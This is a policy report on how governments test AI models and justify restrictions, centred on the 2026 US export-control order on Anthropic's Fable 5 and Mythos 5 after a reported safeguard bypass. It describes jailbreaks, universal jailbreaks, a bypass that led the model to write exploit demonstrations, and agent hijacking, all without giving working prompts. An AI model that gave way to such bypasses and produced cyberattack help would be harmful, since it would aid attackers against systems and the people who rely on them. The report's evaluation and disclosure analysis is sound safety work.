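# Evidence for Government Restrictions on AI Models: What Can Be Published, What Stays Classified, and Who Can Check It

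## How governments test AI models and what a restriction has to show

Governments test advanced AI models to find out whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a biological or chemical weapon, or cause other serious harm. In 2026 the United States government also began to restrict particular models. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The public has seen little of the evidence behind such decisions. To judge them, readers need to know what the tests measure and what else must be true before a test result justifies a restriction.

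### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the testers try to bring out its best performance. The simplest kind is a list of questions with a marking scheme. A harder kind gives the model tools and a task. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a common format called "capture the flag". Testers hide a piece of text (the flag) in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or does not.

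The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a capture-the-flag task on a single attempt may well succeed if the testers let it run code, read the error messages and try fifty more times. Testers can also retrain a model on examples of the task, or strip out its protections. The AI Security Institute wrote that even with all of these methods, it was a long way from claiming to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. So although a success shows that the model has the ability, a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too early. Testers will also overstate what a model can do if they tune their methods on the same tasks that they later score, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and for scoring.

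Models sold to the public come with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block certain answers. A safeguard evaluation tests how well these protections work. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported on a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop the office's investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. This finding concerns the guardrails and does not establish whether a chatbot's plan is any better than one the same person could put together using a search engine.

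A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour. For example, a user who claims to be writing a thriller might get a description of how to defeat one kind of alarm, but the same story wouldn't work for anything else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviour. For example, a user could paste the same block of text in front of any question about breaking into computers and get an answer. Universal jailbreaks are much more dangerous, so a headline about testers jailbreaking a model is incomplete if it doesn't specify which kind they found.

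Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. The direct way to measure it is to give some people the model and others only internet search, then compare their results. If 30 of 100 novices finish a task with search alone and 34 of 100 finish it with the model, the uplift is 4 percentage points, even if the model's answers look alarming. Such studies are slow and need careful design, and the AI Security Institute considered it impractical to run them for every capability of concern. The methods are also unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not open its first draft guidance on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until November 2026, and the comment period runs to February 2027. Even for ordinary automated tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated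 Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A comparison test, in which evaluators run the same test on other available models, is a cheaper substitute for an uplift study. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published one it had run with its American counterpart. The two found that Kimi K3 trails the leading American closed-weight models, whose developers don't release the trained parameters, on cyber capability.

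The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, with more thorough tiers generally taking longer. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, but give low confidence that testers have found the most the model can do. A standard round, with tailored elicitation and some work by human experts, takes one to two weeks. The deepest round, with full expert probing and sometimes a study of human users, takes several weeks. A government that acts within days of an alarming discovery is probably relying on testing close to the lightest tier.

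### Who does the testing

The main American testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's NIST. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. It is now officially called CAISSI, because the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but most documents from 2026 call it CAISI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) covered the change of term in November. The unit tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 provided for testing before release and in classified settings, including on versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

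Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is much larger. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times that, with more than three times the staff. Neither body has regulatory powers of its own, so companies and other departments can ignore its findings, though UK AISI seems to have more influence inside its government than CAISI does.

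The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, joined the testers in 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, its director decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability, making them "covered frontier models". DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August the agency had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

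Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in documents called system cards or model cards. Independent evaluators (research groups outside both government and the companies) do similar work, often as the developers' partners. They normally need the developer's consent to get access to an unreleased model.

### What form a restriction can take

Under an export licence requirement, a company needs the government's permission before it supplies a model to foreign customers. A government can also get a developer to delay a release or limit it to selected customers. Developers sometimes do this on their own. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. A market withdrawal removes a model that people are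 already using. A procurement ban stops government bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying a model, but leaves everyone else free to use it.

These measures stop different people, so they need different evidence, and some need no test result. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that takes effect through procurement. Gizmodo traces that decision to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", which is a dispute about terms of use rather than about what a model did in an evaluation.

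### From a test result to a justified restriction

When a government does restrict a model because it is dangerous, the case rests on five claims:

1. The model can do X, where X is some specific harmful task.
2. Its safeguards do not stop people from using it for X.
3. Other available tools do not already give people X.
4. Likely attackers would get the model.
5. The restriction would prevent that, at an acceptable cost.

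A capability evaluation supports only the claim about ability, not the claims further down the list. Testing a model with its safeguards removed, as CAISI does, is a good way to learn what the model can do, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards on the public version hold. That requires a safeguard evaluation, which measures how hard the safeguards are to bypass. A bypass that took a team of specialists three weeks is a much weaker reason for alarm than one that people are sharing on a forum. Comparison tests and uplift studies help show whether other tools already give people the same help, but their results go out of date whenever someone releases a new model.

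Testing a model cannot establish whether attackers would get it, because that depends on who they are, what they want and what else they could use. The AI Security Institute calls this part of the work risk modelling, which means tracing the specific steps by which a capability could lead to real harm. Risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about those steps and the people who might take them. The institute wrote that without such modelling, evaluation results cannot become "actual assessments of risks". The claim about prevention and cost is a matter of policy and depends on who loses access, including people who use the model for defence, and on whether attackers could get round the rule.

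An invented example shows how the first claim can be true and the restriction still a mistake. A government laboratory tests Model A twice with its safeguards off, and each time the model writes a working attack on a common office router in 14 of 20 attempts. The government then requires an export licence for Model A. A week later, another team runs the same 20 attempts on Model B, which anyone can download for free, and it succeeds 13 times. The laboratory's result was correct, but the licence requirement protects almost nobody because foreign attackers who lose Model A can switch to Model B in an afternoon. Foreign hospitals that were using Model A to find and repair flaws in their routers also lose a tool they had built into their work.

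The same laboratory result would be part of a strong case for acting if Model B had succeeded once in 20 attempts and a universal jailbreak for Model A were circulating online.

Doubts about the separate claims also compound. If officials are 80% sure of each of the first four claims, assuming the earlier ones are true, they should be about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is much less confidence than a striking demonstration tends to produce, but it may be enough to act on if the possible harm is very large and the restriction imposes little burden and is easy to lift.

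Short, temporary restrictions seem justified even without proof of all five claims, because the deepest tests take weeks, a model's release can be hard to reverse, and an official who waits may act too late. These reasons are weaker grounds for leaving a restriction in place once there has been time to run the missing tests. Governments can also do some of the work beforehand. The AI Security Institute aimed to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold, which makes it harder to pick the standard after seeing the score. A clean result is not strong evidence that a model is harmless, since the institute thought the science too young for outside tests to certify any system as safe.

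### Three reasons why evidence stays out of sight

Officials and journalists often use "secret" for three different situations.

Classification is a formal marking on national-security information that makes it unlawful for officials to share it with anyone who lacks a security clearance. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber tests, with assessments going to developers and researchers "as appropriate".

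Commercial confidentiality protects the developer. Competitors would like to have what testers see, which includes unreleased models and sometimes details of how the company built them. The same order makes developers' cooperation subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. UK AISI gives each main company and each pre-release test its own code name. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements giving NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

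Other material is unclassified, but the agency that holds it does not release it. In June 2026 administration officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's remit as leading "unclassified evaluations", so at least some of what it stopped publishing was probably unclassified. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The pause did not cover everything, as NIST lists later CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from a Chinese company.

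Each kind of withheld evidence has a different remedy. Only a reviewer with a clearance can check classified evidence, unless it is declassified. A developer can waive its own commercial confidentiality or agree to a redacted version. An agency that is withholding unclassified results by choice can decide to release them, and Congress or a court may be able to compel it to. A single test report can contain all three kinds of material, and one classified page is not by itself a reason to withhold the rest.

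### What publication and secrecy each cost

Evaluators have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation private. They learn how someone could misuse a model, draw out harmful abilities and remove safeguards, and anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and a later model's score may then reflect memory more than skill. Testers therefore keep private benchmarks, whose questions they never publish. UK AISI guards its methods even from the companies whose models it tests, and has sought guarantees that they will not log its questions.

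When testing is secret, outsiders cannot catch a tester's mistakes. The tester may try harder to draw out one model's abilities than another's, mark answers wrongly or omit a comparison that would have changed the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's role on these grounds, because the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria.

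Secrecy could also hide favouritism. Under the executive order, the government and developers choose "trusted partners" that get early access to the most capable models, and the Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for choosing them. Early access is worth money. If two developers had equally dangerous models and the government restricted only one, keeping the evidence secret would prevent outsiders from telling whether the decision was based on test results or White House connections. Secrecy also deprives other researchers of findings they could have built on, according to Senator Budd's letter.

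The conflict is sharper for some parts of a report than for others. In the invented router case, a criminal could use the attack code but would gain very little from knowing that Model A scored 14 out of 20 and Model B scored 13. Those scores are what a critic of the order would most need.

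## The June 2026 US order on two Anthropic models and the evidence behind it

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two of its newest models, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. The government had never used export-control powers against an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The department did not publish the order or the evidence for it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and from a security expert who read the report that led to the order.

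### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that use Anthropic's models for defensive security work.

Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In a Reuters story that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

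On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, Axios reported. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but offering no further detail.

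The models were still available when the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. President Trump had approved the decision, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

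More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that Sunday asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the main worry was who could get access, because Mythos 5 had never been on public sale.

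The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

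### Why a rule about foreigners shut the models down for everyone

An is-informed letter is a notice from the Commerce Department that a company now needs an export licence for a named item or customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department uses such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop American chip and chip-equipment makers from supplying particular buyers in China without a licence. The department does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with a public rule.

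Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented.

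American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export, even when that person is in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Giving a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office access to the models would therefore have counted as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the only sure way to comply was to cut everyone off.

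This result probably didn't surprise anyone in the administration. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials wanted Fable off the market for Americans as well and used export controls because they were the available tool. The 1 p.m. phone call supports that reading, because Anthropic says the demand was to take both models down altogether. A complete withdrawal needs different evidence from a rule to keep a model away from Russian or Chinese intelligence services, and the letter gave a reason only for the rule.

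The order's legal basis was also uncertain. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. People use Fable this way, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued over this issue.

### The government's account of the evidence

Reuters saw a copy of the 12 June letter. In it, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. According to Anthropic, he gave no specifics about what had prompted the fear.

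Anonymous officials gave varying reasons for the order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials described a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official added that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Another official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above should go through the administration first, so the government could make sure its own defences were ready. The same official said other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, but did not say how anyone had measured this.

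These reasons call for different evidence. If the problem was a flaw in Fable's safeguards, the government needed to know how serious the flaw was. If the problem was that the government's own networks were not ready for an attacker with a model this strong, the flaw hardly mattered, and officials could have objected before 9 June. A charge of recklessness requires evidence of how the company behaved on the phone.

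Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed sources had told the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had or how it had formed the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, publicly defended the decision on 14 July. He was presenting his bureau's budget request to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026) when members questioned him about the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of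 the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's model-testing unit. He also said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Commerce can send an is-informed letter without their review.

Kessler did not name a test, a date or a score in his answer, so it is unclear which evaluation he meant. Amazon called on Thursday evening, and the government was demanding a shutdown by 1 p.m. on Friday. The quickest round of automated tests that the UK AI Security Institute has described takes a few days. CAISI could have reproduced a single bypass overnight, but it could hardly have worked out how much else the same technique unlocked. Kessler may instead have meant pre-release tests of the model's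 abilities, but if so, officials had those results when they let the release go ahead.

### Anthropic's account

On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. The company had already seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

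Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon for two weeks. It had run the same test on weaker models, and several of them found the same flaws, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The government's public account includes no such comparison. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic listed for this part of the test could write the same demonstration. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

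Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions finding and fixing flaws but not the exploit code, possibly because the company had less information then. The detail matters because Anthropic later put exploit development in a "high-risk" category when it listed what Fable's safeguards are meant to stop, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Security teams routinely write short demonstrations that a known flaw is real, and these are far from usable weapons. Even so, the company's phrase for what the technique unlocked, "routine defensive cybersecurity work", seems a generous description of all of it.

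Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, is the one outsider who has described the report in public. She read the copy that Anthropic gave her and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the Amazon researchers had got the model to do what defenders need. The Washington Examiner quoted her more technical summary, in which she said the output included test scripts that someone could develop into exploit code through several further steps. Her account is useful because she is an expert in how companies handle reports of security flaws. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and nobody on the government's side has given a comparable description.

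Accounts differ on how many bypasses there were. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround, while Axios reported only that the other companies had called officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak. Reports from six companies would suggest that the bypass was easy to find if each company had discovered it independently, but not if all six were calling about one discovery.

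As a fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The company said the classifier stops the specific technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

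### How the evidence holds up

The public evidence supports some of the five claims needed to justify a restriction much better than others. The claim about ability is undisputed. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the best human experts, and Fable 5 uses the same underlying model.

Amazon's demonstration bears mainly on the safeguards. One success is enough to prove that a bypass exists, and Anthropic accepts that it did, but it shows almost nothing about how much the bypass unlocks. To find that out, testers would have to try the same technique on harder tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software or carrying out a multi-stage attack, and record how often Fable complied and how often the output worked. Officials told reporters that the bypass unlocked everything, while Anthropic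 wrote that it unlocked one borderline behaviour. Neither has published a test that would settle the disagreement.

Other evidence on Fable's safeguards is mixed. Anthropic said that its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked them for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS noted that the model's documentation described a jailbreak that UK AISI developed within hours and extended within days to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak was not universal, but the second makes the safeguards seem weaker.

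In late July the research group FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each failed at a cost to the attacker of under $300. This is the best outside evidence in Anthropic's favour, although it concerns Fable after the repair. Passing the test also does not guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold. Within a week FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave and a co-author mentioned a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

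Anthropic's comparison tests are the only published results on whether other tools offer the same help as the Amazon technique. If a neutral laboratory reproduced them, that would show that the outputs in the Amazon report gave an attacker nothing new. For those outputs, it would also undercut the fear in Lutnick's letter, because a Chinese intelligence service could get the same help from Kimi K2.7 instead of an American model.

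Even a perfect reproduction would cover only the examples that Amazon's researchers recorded. If the same technique could also have led Fable to flaws that no other model can find, it would not matter that weaker models found the easy ones. The recorded vulnerabilities are also a poor test of the difference between Fable and other models because they were already known, and the other models may have seen them in training. Anthropic's post leaves out the number of attempts and how much help each model had. Anyone who has the Amazon report could easily fill these gaps by getting access to the listed models and rerunning the test.

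The 99% figure also comes from Anthropic, and it covers only one technique, excluding variations on it. It is also a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors for repeated misuse and says that whatever gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need. But Anthropic has not given the figure that matters for security, which is how much effort it takes to get something useful.

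CAISI's opinion would carry more weight than any of this, but the public has it only in Anthropic's paraphrase. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber wrote in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes to CAISI only a general judgement that the safeguards are strong. If the paraphrase is accurate, it is awkward for Kessler, who named CAISI as the source of the department's assessments. But CAISI might have formed its view after 12 June, and a very strong safeguard can still have a flaw. CAISI could clear this up by publishing a one-page unclassified statement.

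No public evidence shows whether dangerous attackers had access or were about to get it. Anthropic bars customers in China, though determined users can often get around such rules. The Semafor report, if true, would be the most important fact in the case and a good reason to keep some intelligence sources secret. But it would not explain why officials never raised the matter with Anthropic, whose user activity records were the obvious place to look for signs of the group.

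It is unclear whether the order did more good than harm. It cut off foreign attackers, but also American hospitals, banks and software firms that might have used Fable to find flaws, and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. A milder remedy was to have Anthropic repair the hole, as it eventually did. The charge of recklessness matters here because a government has a better case for a drastic measure if the developer refuses a mild one. Officials said that Anthropic brushed them off and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not be reached because he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Without a record of the calls, outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right.

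A pause of a few days looks defensible given what officials could have known on 12 June. They had a credible report from a large company, the model's developer had called it uniquely capable, and there was no time to measure the bypass. The case for keeping Fable offline until 30 June is weaker. A comparison test on public models takes days at most, so if Anthropic's results were right, the government could have confirmed them in the first week. The government may have had further evidence that it has not shown.

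The reversal does not settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it. Officials can say that pressure produced a better classifier and a set of commitments, while Anthropic can say there was never much to fix. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he listed the company's promises but, according to press accounts of his letter, did not say whether the original finding had held up. Members of Congress have sent the Commerce Department a letter with questions about the order (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), and in an August letter senators still described the security concern as undisclosed (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

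### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that "jailbreak" covers everything from a curiosity to an emergency, and the two sides had no common way to say which they were talking about. Anthropic proposed one on 30 June and published a fuller draft soon afterwards, drawing on work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

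- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scorer adds the four numbers to get a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the level given by the sum if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

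Under the rule about capability gain, the same jailbreak can be rated CJS-0 or CJS-4 depending on what other tools can do. Suppose someone posts a prompt on a public forum that gets past Model A's safeguards on the first try and makes it write attacks on a common office router and dozens of other devices. The prompt is free, needs no skill and works on almost everything, so it would get top scores for breadth, ease and discoverability. But if Model B, which anyone can download, writes the same attacks just as well without a jailbreak, capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. If instead no other tool can produce attacks this good, and they would speed up even expert hackers and do severe damage, capability gain rises to 4, the highest score. The finding then has top scores on all four criteria and is rated CJS-4.

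*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the same point with a real flaw, Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before its disclosure in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same behaviour would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Reviewers can raise a score when the sum understates how serious a finding is. For example, if a team of specialists spends three months on a bypass that works on one vulnerability and reports it to the developer in confidence, breadth and discoverability both score zero and the total will be modest. If the vulnerability is new, critical and present in very widely used software, reviewers should score the finding higher.

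If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, the Amazon finding would rate CJS-0 on the company's scale. Some suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic designed the scale just after the government had taken its model off the market. But the rule is sound, because it bases the rating on whether other tools already give attackers the same thing. Its weakness is that the whole rating can depend on one comparison, and the result depends on whether the scorer compares only the outputs in the report or everything the technique could have unlocked.

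Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the draft but objected that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often against criteria outsiders can't see, and have an incentive to understate their severity. They wanted researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. They credited Anthropic with opening a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable that requires no nondisclosure agreement, though it pays nothing and doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

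Resilient Cyber drew on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS score for years, but the government dropped that approach because the score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot would get the same rating as the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers, though they are very different events.

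CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic. Three are similar to Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft does not score this separately. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, score it, and then match the response to the result. Responses would range from a simple repair, through access for verified users only, to a full shutdown. Anthropic's draft has no similar scale of government responses, so two parties could agree that a finding is CJS-2 and still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

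In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale makes it harder for one company to adjust the definitions to suit its own incident, but the companies that would be graded still write the rules.

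### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the two White House offices cited security concerns and were still building a framework for testing new models. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

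OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that only about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI described this more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the limit as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). The limit came two weeks after the Anthropic order, when a company might well treat a request as more than a request. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our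 disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order.

The public learned even less about the evidence than it had in Anthropic's case. Officials did not cite a jailbreak, a test score or a threshold that GPT-5.6 had crossed. OpenAI said it had shown the government what the models could do, but did not say what the government had concluded. The only specific reason to emerge was that the testing framework was unfinished, which concerned the government's readiness rather than anything the model had done.

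There was also no letter this time, so a court or a rival company had no stated legal ground to examine. The limit covered all three versions, although OpenAI described Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. Unless Terra was much better at hacking than its general performance suggests, holding it back would have kept very little from an attacker who could already use GPT-5.5.

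## Published government test reports

The administration published no test results for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. But three weeks after OpenAI's limited launch, CAISI released a 21-page report on a Chinese model, with scores, margins of error and test settings. A week later it released another report, written with UK AISI, and in May it had released a shorter one on a different Chinese model. The three reports show roughly how much a government can publish about a model that can attack computers.

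### What the reports disclose

All three models are open-weight, meaning that their developers let anyone download the trained parameters.

CAISI's May report covers DeepSeek V4 Pro (V4), which CAISI tested on nine benchmarks in five subjects, from hacking to competition maths. The report lists V4's scores beside those of three American models. It also lists the chips and agent software CAISI used and the token budget for the hacking and programming tests. A token is a word or part of a word, so the budget limits how long a model can work. To rule out setup errors, CAISI reran a science test for which DeepSeek had published a score and got the same result.

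CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of the three. It gives a margin of error for almost every score and adds tests of the model's safeguards and of its resistance to agent hijacking, in which an AI assistant follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document. The appendix covers choices that can change a result. For example, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for maths questions, and noted that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI had the American models' outer safeguards switched off for the ability tests, but the refusals trained into the models remained and could still have lowered scores. It tested safeguards on the versions that ordinary customers get.

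The much shorter *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from one test of writing attack code and one simulated attack on a company network. The two institutes wrote that the "specifics" of how Kimi K3 was hosted had limited them to a selective set of tests, but did not explain them.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May) | GLM-5.2 (July) | Kimi K3 (July) |
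|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Nine benchmarks | Nine benchmarks, plus safeguard and hijacking tests | One exploit benchmark and one simulated network |
| Margins of error | On overall scores | On nearly all benchmark scores and on overall scores | On exploit and overall scores |
| Settings | Chips, agent software, token budgets | The same, plus safeguard settings and message limits | Token limit for the network attack, safeguard settings |
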